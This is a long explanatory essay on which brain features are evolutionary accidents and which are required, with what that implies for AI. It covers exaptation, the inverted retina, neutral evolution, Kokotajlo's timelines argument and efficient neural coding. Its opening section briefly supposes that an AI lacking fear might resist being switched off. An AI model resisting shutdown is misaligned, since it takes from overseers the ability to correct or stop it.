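# How much of the brain's complexity is evolutionary accident, how much is necessary, and what this implies for AI

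## What makes a feature of the brain accidental or required

The human brain evolved from the nervous systems of much simpler animals, and it has to keep a body alive as well as perceive, learn and plan. Some of its features may be necessary for any kind of intelligence. Others may be left over from an ancestor, serve only to maintain living tissue, or have arisen by chance and persisted. Biologists disagree about how much of the brain falls into each category.

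If a task requires a certain feature of the brain, an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the task will have some version of that feature, whether or not its developers meant to build one. If the feature exists only because neurons need upkeep, or because we inherited it from an early fish, an AI may lack it, along with any values that come with it. The distinction matters most for sleep, emotion and drives such as hunger. An AI with nothing like fear, for instance, might not mind being switched off, or might resist it for a different reason.

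### Brains and trained networks

A brain works through neurons, cells that send electrical signals along a thin fibre called the axon and pass them to other cells at junctions called synapses. Learning consists largely of changes in how strongly synapses transmit. Glia, the other main class of brain cell, support the neurons. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning in humans. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates temperature, hunger, thirst and hormones.

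Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. Their abilities depend on their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each simple unit influences others. A training program adjusts these weights automatically. In pretraining on text, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of writing, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In training by reward, a rule called the reward function scores what the system does, and the program strengthens the behavior that scored well. Neither process has to maintain a living body or work around an ancestor's anatomy, so trained networks make a useful comparison with brains. The comparison is imperfect because a network trained on human writing may pick up traces of a human trait by imitation, even where no task requires the trait.

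### Adaptation, by-product, reuse and kludge

Ordinary talk of what a part of the body is "for" doesn't distinguish what the part does now from how it came to exist. The biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) separated the two in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, using an example from architecture. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and between the arches lie four tapering triangular spaces, which they called spandrels. Mounting a dome on four arches creates four such spaces whether or not the builder wants them. Each spandrel in St Mark's holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a biblical river, and the mosaics fit so well that a visitor could mistake them for the reason the spaces exist.

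In biology, a spandrel is a feature that arises as a by-product of another feature. Gould's *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) stresses that such by-products are necessary, given the design decision that produces them. A feature can therefore be both accidental and required. Architectural spandrels, for example, are spaces that necessarily result from placing a dome on arches, although nobody set out to make them.

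Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, set out the vocabulary that many biologists now use. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection built for its current role. An exaptation is a useful feature that selection built for another role, or did not build at all, and that later took on its current use. They illustrate this with a common scenario for feathers, which they do not treat as settled fact. Feathers first kept an animal warm, then larger ones on the arms helped it catch insects, and only later did they serve for flight. They wrote that a small, feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. In the 1990s, fossil hunters in China began to find feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

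Their other example comes from Darwin. A young mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal and may be necessary for birth. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have the same unfused joints, called sutures. A feature can therefore be necessary for a function it did not evolve to serve.

*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that the word "exaptation" confuses more than it clarifies. Its example is a penguin's wing, an older structure once used for flying that selection modified for swimming. The objection to the word seems fair, since almost every adaptation began as something else, but the distinction between a feature's present use and its origin still holds.

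Vilarroya (2021), in *Nothing in Cognitive Neuroscience Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution*, argues that researchers should assume a trait of the brain is not an adaptation until they have evidence that it is. He cites the hypothesis that the brain's newer abilities largely recombine older parts. For example, Broca's area, a patch of cortex known for its role in speech, also takes part in arithmetic. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, goes further and counts as spandrels the thousands of things a large brain can do that had nothing to do with why selection enlarged it. Writing must be one of them, since it is only about five thousand years old.

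Vilarroya also points out that a trait spreads if it outdoes its competitors, so selection guarantees only that it is good enough. Evolution can therefore produce kludges, clumsy arrangements that work but exist because of how they were built up, not because the task requires them. A reused part isn't necessarily a kludge, because it can serve its new purpose very well.

### Four senses of "required"

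Calling a feature of the brain required tells us little unless we say what requires it. The task requires a feature if any system that can do the task must have it, regardless of what the system is made of or how it arose. For example, an animal or a robot that returns to a remembered place must store some information about where that place is. The body requires a feature if living tissue would fail without it. Control of breathing is not part of solving a geometry problem, but a person's brain needs the oxygen that breathing supplies to solve one.

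The brain's materials require a feature if it compensates for a limitation of neurons. A thin, bare axon in a vertebrate carries signals at about walking pace, so the fast routes have a fatty sheath, myelin, that speeds them up. Copper wire doesn't need one. Finally, ancestry requires a feature if later parts have come to depend on it. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, compare the genome to a recipe in which each step depends on the earlier ones having gone as usual. A change to an early step usually ruins what follows, so old arrangements persist long after the circumstances that produced them have gone.

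People who want to show that a feature matters tend to use one of three arguments, and none of them reaches the task.

If a feature evolved, some route led to it from an earlier animal, but selection may not have favoured it. Gould and Lewontin discuss an experiment in which the researcher Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates less after the eggs had been laid than before. Barash explained this as an evolved defence against being cuckolded. Gould and Lewontin replied that each male might simply have recognised the dummy from earlier visits. When other biologists repeated the experiment in a related species, the males never attacked their mates.

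A feature's universality is evidence that it is required, but the strength of that evidence depends on which animals share it. All vertebrates have a common ancestor, so a trait found in all of them may have evolved only once and been inherited. A trait found in every animal with a brain is stronger evidence, but all those brains are built from neurons, and the trait may be a response to a limit of neurons. At best, then, universality among animals is evidence that brains built from neurons need the trait.

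If removing part of the brain kills an animal, that shows the body needs that part. For example, an animal dies when the breathing centres of its brainstem are destroyed, but this leaves open whether reasoning needs anything like them.

The claim that a task requires a particular feature of the brain is hard to prove, but a single working system that can do the task without that feature is enough to refute it.

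### The retina as a worked example

All four meanings can be applied to the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. In vertebrates, the retina grows out of the brain, and its photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, point away from the lens. The neurons that process their signals and the axons that carry the results to the brain lie in front of them, so light has to pass through both layers before reaching the photoreceptors. In an octopus, the photoreceptors face the light.

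Seeing evidently does not require the vertebrate order. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Hanke and Kelber, 2020) describes an animal that actively scans its surroundings and easily tells objects apart, using eyes about 20 millimetres across, compared with about 24 in humans. The octopus did not inherit these eyes from an ancestor it shares with vertebrates, because the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye (*A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, 2025). Both eyes have a lens that projects an image onto a sheet of receptors. This shared feature is a better candidate for a requirement, but only for camera-type eyes, since insects see without a single large lens.

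Whether a feature counts as accidental or required depends a lot on how it is described. The vertebrate retina contains several kinds of neuron that process the image before it leaves the eye, whereas the octopus retina consists of receptors and supporting cells, and the processing happens in large optic lobes in the brain. Having image-processing neurons inside the eye is therefore contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise without loss of the capacity, but processing the image somewhere is probably required. The same ambiguity affects arguments about emotion and sleep, where a loosely described function may be required even if its familiar biological version is not.

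Ancestry explains the order of the retina's layers. On Cisek and Hayden's account, light-sensitive cells in an early ancestor sat on a flat plate of nerve tissue and pointed outward. When the plate folded into a tube, as it still does in vertebrate embryos, the cells ended up pointing into the hollow centre. This did no harm to a nearly transparent animal that used light to set its daily rhythm and occasionally to escape a passing shadow. Later, parts of the tube bulged out sideways and became eyes, and the receptors kept their old orientation. Turning them round would have disrupted the steps of development that set up the rest of the visual circuitry, and keeping the layers in front transparent was easier. Octopuses and squid, by contrast, never form such a tube.

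The details of this history are still unsettled. Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, reports that the neurobiologists Dan-E. Nilsson, Tom Baden and colleagues propose that the paired eyes began as two hollows in a single eye on top of the head, in animals that lived about 560 million years ago. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved in the project, called the idea compelling but said the question was not yet settled. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (2024) traces the order of layers in the vertebrate retina to a light-sensitive patch that bulged outward, and the order in the octopus retina to one that folded inward. In both accounts, the peculiarities of the vertebrate retina result from how and where it first formed.

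The materials matter because neurons scatter light, so an image that crosses layers of them should blur. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, found out why it blurs less than expected. They shone light through guinea pig retinas with the photoreceptors removed and saw a regular pattern of bright spots where more light came through. Using dyes and antibodies, they identified the clear paths as Müller cells, funnel-shaped glia that span the whole thickness of the retina, about 150 micrometres. The stalk of a Müller cell has a higher refractive index than the neurons around it (1.380 against 1.358), and an optical fibre confines light through the same kind of difference. The team then held single cells between two optical fibres, one delivering light and the other collecting it. When the fibres were deliberately misaligned,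 up to nine times as much light reached the collecting fibre with a cell in place as without one.

Later experiments suggested that Müller cells also sort light by colour, sending red and green light to the receptors for daylight and blue light to those for dim light. *Glia Regulate the Development, Function, and Plasticity of the Visual System* (2022) cautions that nobody had yet shown that this matters in a living animal's intact eye.

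Müller cells show that the vertebrate eye's layout works, but they don't prove that the layout is no flaw, as its defenders claim. The cells guide light through the tissue in front of the receptors. Because that tissue scatters light, an eye with this layout needs such guides, but the layout itself was inherited from ancestors. In the fovea, the small patch that gives humans their sharpest vision, the inner layers are absent from in front of the receptors, which suggests that these layers still impair vision somewhat elsewhere. Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, grants that vertebrate retinas have sophisticated features that octopus retinas lack, but still regards the arrangement as a poor one that needed compensation.

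A better defence of the inverted retina is that it saves space. A camera eye needs a gap between lens and receptors, and the vertebrate eye puts neurons in part of that gap. Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, conclude that this makes the inverted retina superior, especially in small eyes, and that it probably helped vertebrates evolve image-forming eyes. Baden and Nilsson also argue that the inverted design has benefits that evolution might never have exploited if the eye had started the other way round. If these arguments are right, Cisek and Hayden go too far in saying that nothing about the arrangement is adaptive. The arrangement could still have originated as the accident they describe, in which case its space-saving benefit would be an exaptation.

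Some features are also required because the brain is living tissue. The retina, like the rest of the brain, uses a lot of oxygen. *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye* reconstructs a thin retina with no additional oxygen supply in an early ancestor of the bony fishes, and finds that three types of retinal capillary evolved and disappeared repeatedly among its descendants, always together with changes in retinal thickness. A thick retina needs the extra blood to get enough oxygen, a requirement that a digital camera's sensor doesn't have.

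All vertebrates inherited the inverted retina, and none could easily have changed it, so its presence in all of them is weak evidence that the layout is efficient. *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, an article from the optics society SPIE, nevertheless infers from this that the layout must be efficient. The octopus is more informative because its eye evolved independently and its retina is not inverted.

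### Three views of the whole brain

For the brain as a whole, rather than just the retina, there are three broad competing views. The first is that brains are largely accumulated accidents. Selection kept what worked, later parts came to depend on it, and some complexity may have grown without any selection in its favour, a process biologists call constructive neutral evolution. On this view, most of the brain's peculiarities would be a poor guide to AI. The second, opposing view is that brains are close to the best design possible within their limits on energy, space and signalling speed. An odd-looking feature would then usually solve a real problem, and its relevance to AI would depend on whether a computer faces the same problem.

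Another view divides the brain by function. A general learning system, mainly the cortex, gets its content from experience, while inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives that steer it. If so, an AI might learn as the brain does but have quite different drives, or drives that its developers chose badly.

These views can each be right about different parts. The retina's layout looks like an accident, but the cells that guide light through it look like good engineering.

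Several kinds of evidence could help separate accidental features from required ones. Features that evolved more than once can help distinguish the demands of a task from the effects of ancestry, but not from the effects of building with neurons, since every lineage uses them. AI systems are made of different materials, so they can help with the second distinction. Very small nervous systems show how little tissue a capacity needs. Brain damage shows what a particular brain depends on, but it can hide a requirement when the brain has spare copies of a part (redundancy) or different parts that can do the same job (degeneracy). When healthy animals of one species behave alike with differently tuned circuits, the behaviour does not require one exact tuning.

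## The view that brains are largely accumulated accidents

Evolution never builds a brain from scratch. It modifies nervous systems that already work, and natural selection can only keep changes that leave them working. People who see the brain as largely an accumulation of accidents start from this point, though they point to different accidents.

### Tinkering, poor parts and kluges

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French geneticist François Jacob (1977) compared evolution to a tinkerer, who has no plan and makes something workable out of whatever is lying about. He objected to the common comparison with an engineer, who works to a plan with materials and tools made for the job. A good engineer gets close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Lungs are one of Jacob's examples of tinkering. Some fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of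 the gullet. A larger surface helped, so pouches of gullet gradually grew into lungs.

Separate lineages that face the same problem tend to evolve different solutions. Eyes, for example, evolved many times and use at least three optical principles. Jacob concluded that life on another planet would almost certainly not produce anything that looked like a human. By the same reasoning, an artificial mind need not resemble ours.

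Two of his examples come from the brain. He regarded sexual pleasure as a makeshift solution. Birds court and mate by fairly rigid inherited programmes, but as behaviour became more flexible, something else had to push animals to reproduce, and feelings of pleasure and discomfort, which probably already existed, could do this. His other example was the whole human brain. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he held that evolution had added a new cortex, which handles thought, to an older structure that handles emotion, and that the two had never become fully coordinated. He compared the result to a horse cart with a jet engine attached.

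Linden (2008), in *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition*, a lecture that draws on his book *The Accidental Mind*, starts with the flaws of the neuron. Neurons leak signals to their neighbours, fire at most about a thousand times a second, and carry signals at roughly a millionth of the speed of electricity in copper. A signal that reaches a synapse triggers the release of a chemical transmitter only about one time in three. Linden thinks this design has hardly changed since jellyfish-like animals first had neurons, some 600 million years ago. A clever brain made of such parts needs a vast number of them, and he puts the human total at a hundred billion neurons with about five thousand connections each, or 500 trillion connections. Our 23,000 or so genes cannot specify that many, so experience has to finish the wiring. This capacity to be rewired by experience also makes memory possible, so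 on this account memory came out of a work-around for poor parts. Linden then extends the argument through long childhoods to marriage, a step he calls extreme speculation.

The account of memory is an ingenious explanation of how our ancestors came to learn from experience, but it doesn't show whether a mind could do without learning. Artificial networks run on fast, reliable chips, yet they also learn their connection strengths from experience, because no programmer could set them all by hand. The task therefore seems to require learning, even if animals first came to learn because their brains had poor components.

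Linden also holds that brains evolve only by addition, as if someone had to build a racing car by adding parts to a Model T Ford without removing any. His best evidence is blindsight. In the 1970s, Larry Weiskrantz at Oxford studied people blinded by damage to the visual cortex. He asked them to post a letter through a slot that was either horizontal or vertical. They protested that they would only be guessing, but many of them turned the letter the right way much more often than they would have by chance. Signals from the eye also travel to an older visual centre in the midbrain, which can guide the hand without the person being aware of seeing anything.

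*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* points out that neurobiologists have long rejected the idea that brains evolved by adding new layers on top of old ones, though some psychologists still teach it. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to a "reptile" layer, were already present in the earliest jawed fish, and that the earliest mammals already had a well-formed neocortex, supposedly the latest addition. This weakens Jacob's brain example more than his general argument. He contrasted the brain with the wing, which evolution made by reshaping a leg, and he expected conflict in the brain because its new part had only been added to the old ones. If evolution reshaped the whole brain as it reshaped the leg, that reason for expecting conflict disappears.

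The blindsight example still holds after the correction, because the eye does feed two visual systems. But an old system isn't a kludge just because a newer one exists. The midbrain route helps a person duck when a ball comes at their head, and it may well be worth having. *Brain Evolution*, a review of *The Accidental Mind*, criticizes Linden for calling the brain's design unintelligent without citing recent research in support.

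The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the mind's mistakes as evidence for this view in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is a variant spelling of "kludge". He compares evolution to a climb in which every step must go up, so a population can get stuck on a low peak if the way to a higher one leads down through worse designs. His main example is memory. A computer finds each stored item by its address, which he calls postal-code memory, whereas people rely on context and cues and often misremember. He also cites our inconsistent choices, which he blames on two systems that work against each other. According to a review in the Inlander, a weekly newspaper, he holds that the reflexive system evolved before the deliberative one.

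*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* accepts that evolution is path-dependent but finds most of Marcus's examples unconvincing. An apparent flaw could be a kludge, but it could also be an adaptation whose purpose we have missed, a trade-off for doing something else well, or a once-useful tendency that works badly in modern surroundings. Marcus tends to show that people make an error and then assume that a kludge causes it. He judges human memory against perfect recall without asking how much storage that would need, how long a search would take, or whether a mind that kept everything could still generalise. The review cites an experiment, published in 1993, in which Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to learn grammatical relationships. With a large memory from the start, the network missed the basic patterns. When Elman first limited its memory to a few words and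 then enlarged it in stages, the network learned more than the unrestricted version.

One small network is weak evidence about people, but the objection is good. Marcus would need to show that a different kind of memory could do everything ours does with similar resources and fewer mistakes. Language models also get facts wrong and invent them, despite having no animal ancestry, so unreliable recall may simply come with learning from examples.

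### Complexity that grows without being useful

Jacob, Linden and Marcus all assume that natural selection worked as well as its poor materials allowed. Constructive neutral evolution is a more radical idea, because it allows complexity to grow even when selection favours none of the steps. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named the process in 1999, building on work by Patrick Covello and Michael Gray.

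*The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) explains the process with two proteins, A and B. Cells are crowded, and B happens to stick to A. The contact does nothing useful, and by recent estimates as many as a fifth of the contacts between human proteins may be of this kind. Then a mutation changes A's shape so that A could no longer work alone. Selection would normally remove the mutation, but B happens to hold A in a working shape, so the organism is no worse off. The mutation can now spread by genetic drift, which is change due to chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave. Once it has spread, the cell does what it did before but needs B for A to work, so selection now removes mutations that break the contact.

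Stoltzfus called B's unused ability an excess capacity. Gray and colleagues describe the masking of the mutation as presuppression, because the remedy is there before the fault. This order is the theory's main attraction, because the population never has to survive with an uncorrected fault. In the usual account it does, because a harmful fault spreads first and a complicated repair evolves afterwards. B may well be an adaptation with its own function, and only its contact with A has to be accidental.

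The process can also reverse, but usually more mutations would deepen a dependence than would undo it. Gray and colleagues therefore compare it to a ratchet and call the result "irremediable complexity".

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose that a pair of proteins is either independent or dependent, that ten possible mutations would make it dependent, and that only one would make it independent again. All eleven are neutral, and each arises and spreads at the same rate, *u*. Let *p* be the share of time that the pair spends in the dependent state. In the long run, moves in the two directions have to balance:

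10*u*(1 − *p*) = *up*, so *p* = 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Dependence is the usual state only because there are more ways to become dependent than to become independent again. It gives the organism no advantage. In a cell with a hundred such pairs, about ninety-one would be dependent at any given time.

The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* may be an extreme real case. Its cell must edit the messages from many of its genes before they can make working proteins. The editing takes more than a thousand guide molecules and seventy proteins, which insert or delete chemical letters at over three thousand places, and it only restores the messages to what they were in an ancestor. In *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) suggest that the editing machinery came first and made the errors harmless, and that errors then accumulated until the parasite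 could not live without the machinery. They add that selection has probably improved the editing since, so neutral growth and adaptation can alternate in shaping the same structure.

The theory has some experimental support at the molecular level. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite a recent demonstration by Després and colleagues, and *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* describes an earlier one by Finnigan and colleagues, who studied a ring of proteins in a fungal pump. After a gene duplicates, each copy can lose a different part of the original's abilities, and the ring then needs both. Most of the other proposed cases are reconstructions of events that nobody can rerun. The critic Dave Speijer has asked whether the theory is more than a complicated description of drift. The reply is that drift alone has no direction, but the process gains one because more mutations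 create dependence than remove it.

Whole organs might come to depend on each other in the same way. Starfish have no liver, and other cells in the human body can do some of the liver's jobs. Because blood carries the liver's products everywhere, other tissues could have harmlessly lost the ability to do those jobs themselves, and the body would then have needed the liver.

The theory is still a proposal for nervous systems. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit suggest that interactions among neurons, glands and muscles could mask harmful changes just as protein B does. Their example of needlessly complicated behaviour is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. Depending on the species, workers bow, tremble, dart at the queen or freeze. Queens placed among workers of another species often lay anyway. This supports the idea that the ritual is more elaborate than it needs to be, but it fits the theory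 awkwardly, because constructive neutral evolution should leave parts that the system can no longer do without.

### Drift and the nervous system

Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, makes a more general case for chance in the brain, based on population size. A harmful version of a gene reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction *s*. The effective population size, *N*ₑ, is roughly the number of individuals in an idealised, randomly breeding population that would drift as much as the real one. Selection acts with strength *s* and drift with strength 1/*N*ₑ, so chance dominates when *N*ₑ*s* is much smaller than one. Kim gives *N*ₑ as at least a hundred million for bacteria, a hundred thousand to a million for invertebrates, and only ten thousand to a hundred thousand for vertebrates.

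Under Kim's formula, if dependence between the invented proteins above reduces fitness by a small fraction *s*, the odds of finding the pair dependent fall from 10:1 to 10*e*^(−2*N*ₑ*s*):1. The odds are even when *N*ₑ*s* is about 1.15. In a vertebrate population with an *N*ₑ of ten thousand, dependence remains the likelier state until it reduces fitness by about one part in 8,700. In bacteria with an *N*ₑ of a hundred million, the threshold is about one part in 87 million. Animals with large brains are therefore among the least likely to lose slightly wasteful arrangements.

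If brains are largely accumulated accidents, one would expect their signalling to be full of waste, which Kim concedes looks clearly false. Neural codes, the patterns of firing that carry information, often seem efficient, especially near the senses. Kim's explanation is that selection acts on behaviour and, fairly directly, on the codes that guide it, but only weakly on the underlying molecular settings, which can drift as long as the circuit still works. In simulations of a small lobster circuit that drives the gut, about four million combinations of settings produced much the same rhythm.

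Kim's direct evidence for waste in brains is weaker. In vertebrates, even the primary visual cortex carries signals about the animal's own movements, while the sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans* do not. Kim speculates that drift left vertebrates with this redundancy, but the signals could help an animal distinguish its own movement from movement in the scene. Kim also grants that a determined theorist can always explain a feature by a purpose or a historical accident, so neither kind of explanation is easy to refute.

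If the argument about levels is right, the accidents are mostly in the fine detail of cells and molecules, which AI developers do not copy anyway. Selection has most strongly shaped the functions closest to behaviour, which an AI might have to share.

### Does a complicated brain mean that AI is hard?

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence that powerful AI is far off. People who doubted that it was near have often pointed to both.

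1. Suppose that AI capable of transforming the world needed only a simple neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long.
2. Human brains would still have evolved to look the way they do.
3. We should therefore expect to find a complex, mysterious and efficient brain whether AI is easy or hard.
4. An observation that we expect equally in both cases cannot tell us which one we are in.

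The argument depends mainly on the second step, for which Kokotajlo gives five reasons. Evolved things tend to be hard for us to understand even where a simple design would work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth even harder, so selection strongly favored clever ways of saving tissue. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time to die from predators or accidents, so instincts had to replace some of the learning. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so the search for clever tricks required almost no extra resources. Finally, a blank brain might be very capable and still fail to pursue reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may be there to point it at the right goals.

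The fourth step is about probability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a brain like ours were 95 per cent likely in a world where AI is easy to build and 99 per cent likely in a world where it is hard. Someone who began with even odds would, after seeing such a brain, think it about 51 per cent likely that AI is hard to build.

The brain's complexity is a poor guide to how hard its task is, whether the brain is efficient or wasteful. Kokotajlo describes it as efficient, because evolution had to economise on energy and training, while under the accident view it is wasteful.

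The comparison with flight is an imagined debate in the late 1800s. One side says that a flying machine will come soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. The other side replies that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance, and that evolution needed an immense number of generations to produce them. To see who would have been right, Kokotajlo had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures on historical engines. Their power-to-weight ratios rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed before he saw the data that this ratio would be the key variable. The dataset lacks many early engines, mostly counts whole locomotives as steam engines, and takes the figure for muscle from a single species of bird. He infers that the Wright brothers flew first because of their insight, but that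 progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived.

Kokotajlo allowed that a feature of the brain could count against AI arriving soon if it met two conditions: capable AI must probably need it, and developers must be unlikely to obtain it soon after they have networks and training runs of sufficient size. His test case was data efficiency, since people learn from far fewer examples than the networks of 2021 did. A person who learned as slowly as those networks would be severely disabled, but that doesn't show that AI needs to learn faster. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes fly. A better argument would be that work such as running a company offers too few examples for a slow learner, and that larger networks improve too gradually to close the gap. Kokotajlo thought this argument sound in form but did not accept it,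 because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly against aeroplanes by pointing to energy efficiency or flight control.

Kokotajlo also made a mistake about flight control. To show that ample power makes clever design unnecessary, he imagined a crude U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise a craft held up by rotors. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake and later wrote that the example had contradicted his point, though he still stood by the point itself. The mistake suggests that a more powerful engine does not solve every design problem.

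Another reader replied with the example of nuclear fusion. Stars sustain fusion through their enormous mass. An optimist could have said that temperature and pressure were the key variables and that better magnets would solve the remaining problems, but decades of such work had not produced a power station. Flight may also be an easy case, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while only one lineage evolved human intelligence. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and wanted a wider survey of attempts to engineer something that nature already does. Progress in AI since 2021 has favoured his optimist over the fusion comparison. His point about complexity doesn't depend on this progress, because the brain would look just as complicated if AI had turned out to be as hard as fusion.

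## The view that brains are close to the best design for their limits

An adult human brain runs on only about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Some neuroscientists accept that neurons are awkward components but think evolution has built them into nervous systems that come close to the best that limited energy, space and signalling speed allow.

Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin make the fullest case for this view in their book *Principles of Neural Design* (2015). Linden counts slow signalling among the neuron's flaws, but Sterling and Laughlin consider it efficient. An axon twice as wide can carry roughly twice as many signals per second but takes up four times the volume, so many thin, slow axons can usually carry a message in less space than a few thick, fast ones. They also argue that brains send only the information that the receiver needs, and send it no faster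 than necessary. In *Efficiency in neural information processing* (2012), Knuutila reviews the evidence for several such rules and notes that engineers follow similar ones in electronics.

### What a signal costs

A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. A spike, the brief electrical pulse that travels down an axon, lets some of these ions across, and molecular pumps use energy to put them back. Ions also cross at the receiving side of a synapse when a signal arrives. David Attwell and Laughlin estimated in 2001 that spikes accounted for about 47 per cent of the energy a rodent's grey matter uses for signalling, and the receiving side of synapses for about 34 per cent. Later measurements showed that mammalian spikes use less energy than they had assumed, which means that synapses use more energy than spikes.

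Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex's energy supply might allow fewer than one per cent of its neurons to be strongly active at the same time.

Signals that use a lot of energy favour a sparse code, in which few neurons are active at once. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a group of neurons has to distinguish a hundred situations. A hundred neurons can do it with one active at a time, fifteen can do it with two active, because they form 105 different pairs, and ten can do it with three active. If each neuron uses one unit of energy for maintenance and *a* extra units when active, the three codes use 100 + *a*, 15 + 2*a* and 10 + 3*a* units. The code with three active neurons uses the least energy at *a* = 2, the code with two does at *a* = 20, and the code with one does when *a* is above 85. A sparser code uses less energy for activity but more for maintenance, so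 whether it saves energy overall depends on the ratio between what a neuron uses for each.

### Efficient coding and the fly's eye

The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed around 1960 that sensory systems encode their natural stimuli efficiently. In this hypothesis, called efficient coding, a sensory neuron uses its limited range of responses to convey as much as possible about the signals the animal normally encounters. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) stresses that a code can be efficient only for a particular distribution of signals, so the theory has to start from the animal's surroundings.

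Imagine a cell with only four distinguishable levels of response. It conveys the most, two bits per response, if it uses all four equally often. Natural scenes contain many small contrasts and few extreme ones, so a cell that simply responded in proportion to contrast might use its two middle levels 45 per cent of the time each and its outer levels 5 per cent each. It would then convey only about 1.47 bits. To do better, the cell should respond steeply over the common contrasts and flatly over the rare ones. If *P*(*s*) is the share of natural contrasts that fall below *s*, and *R* is the cell's full range, the best response curve is

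*r*(*s*) = *R* × *P*(*s*).

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, tested this on the blowfly. Six of the fly's photoreceptors receive light from the same point in the scene and feed one larger cell, whose voltage varies smoothly with the light. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, added them up into the curve *P*(*s*), and compared it with the cell's measured responses. The two matched closely. This is strong evidence because the prediction came from measurements of the scenes and left almost nothing to adjust afterwards. Later experiments found that a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly rescales its response as the spread of velocities changes, which also lets it convey nearly as much information as it can.

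Even Kim, who stresses chance, would expect the fly result in neurons so close to the senses. The result does not necessarily apply to memory or planning, where nobody has an equally clear measure of what the neurons should convey.

### Saving wire

Long axons take up space, use energy and delay signals. Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004), in *Maps in the Brain*, infer that among layouts with the same connections, selection should favour the one with the least wire. They support this with a thought experiment in which the neurons in a patch of cortex are scrambled but keep all their connections. The circuit would work as before, apart from any effect of chemicals that drift between cells. Only the length of the wires would change, so wire length must explain why the neurons had an orderly arrangement.

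Visual cortex is arranged this way. Neighbouring neurons usually respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so together they form a map of it. Axons from neighbouring retinal cells scatter within the optic nerve and regroup at the far end, so the cortex does not simply inherit this order from the nerve. Early vision mostly compares nearby points, and the map puts the neurons that compare them close together.

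The principle also makes a more specific prediction about the macaque's visual cortex. In parts of it, neurons that favour the left eye form stripes that alternate with stripes of neurons that favour the right eye. Where one eye's share drops below about 40 per cent, its stripes should break up into patches, and they do so at roughly that point.

Cherniak (1994), in *Philosophy and Computational Neuroanatomy*, borrowed his method from microchip design, where engineers try to place connected components close together. He first asked why the brain is in the head. In humans and in the worm *C. elegans*, more nerve fibres connect the brain to places in front of it than behind it, so the brain needs the least wiring when it is as far forward as possible.

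The worm allowed a stricter test, because biologists had mapped nearly all the connections among its 302 neurons. Most of these neurons sit in clusters called ganglia. Computers checked all 39,916,800 possible orders of the eleven movable clusters along the body, and the worm's real order needed the least wire.

The individual neurons of *C. elegans* are placed less efficiently than its ganglia. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) used a program to swap the positions of 277 neurons while keeping their connections, and found a layout with 48 per cent less wire. This result and Cherniak's can both be true because his search moved only whole ganglia, not individual neurons.

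Some neurons may have to stay near a muscle or a sense organ, so Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, fixed the sensory and motor neurons and moved only the 86 that mainly connect other neurons. The worm's real network had 663 millimetres of wire, measured in straight lines between cell bodies. The best layout had 430 millimetres, and random layouts averaged 955. By this measure, the real layout saves a little over half as much wire as the best one does, compared with random placement.

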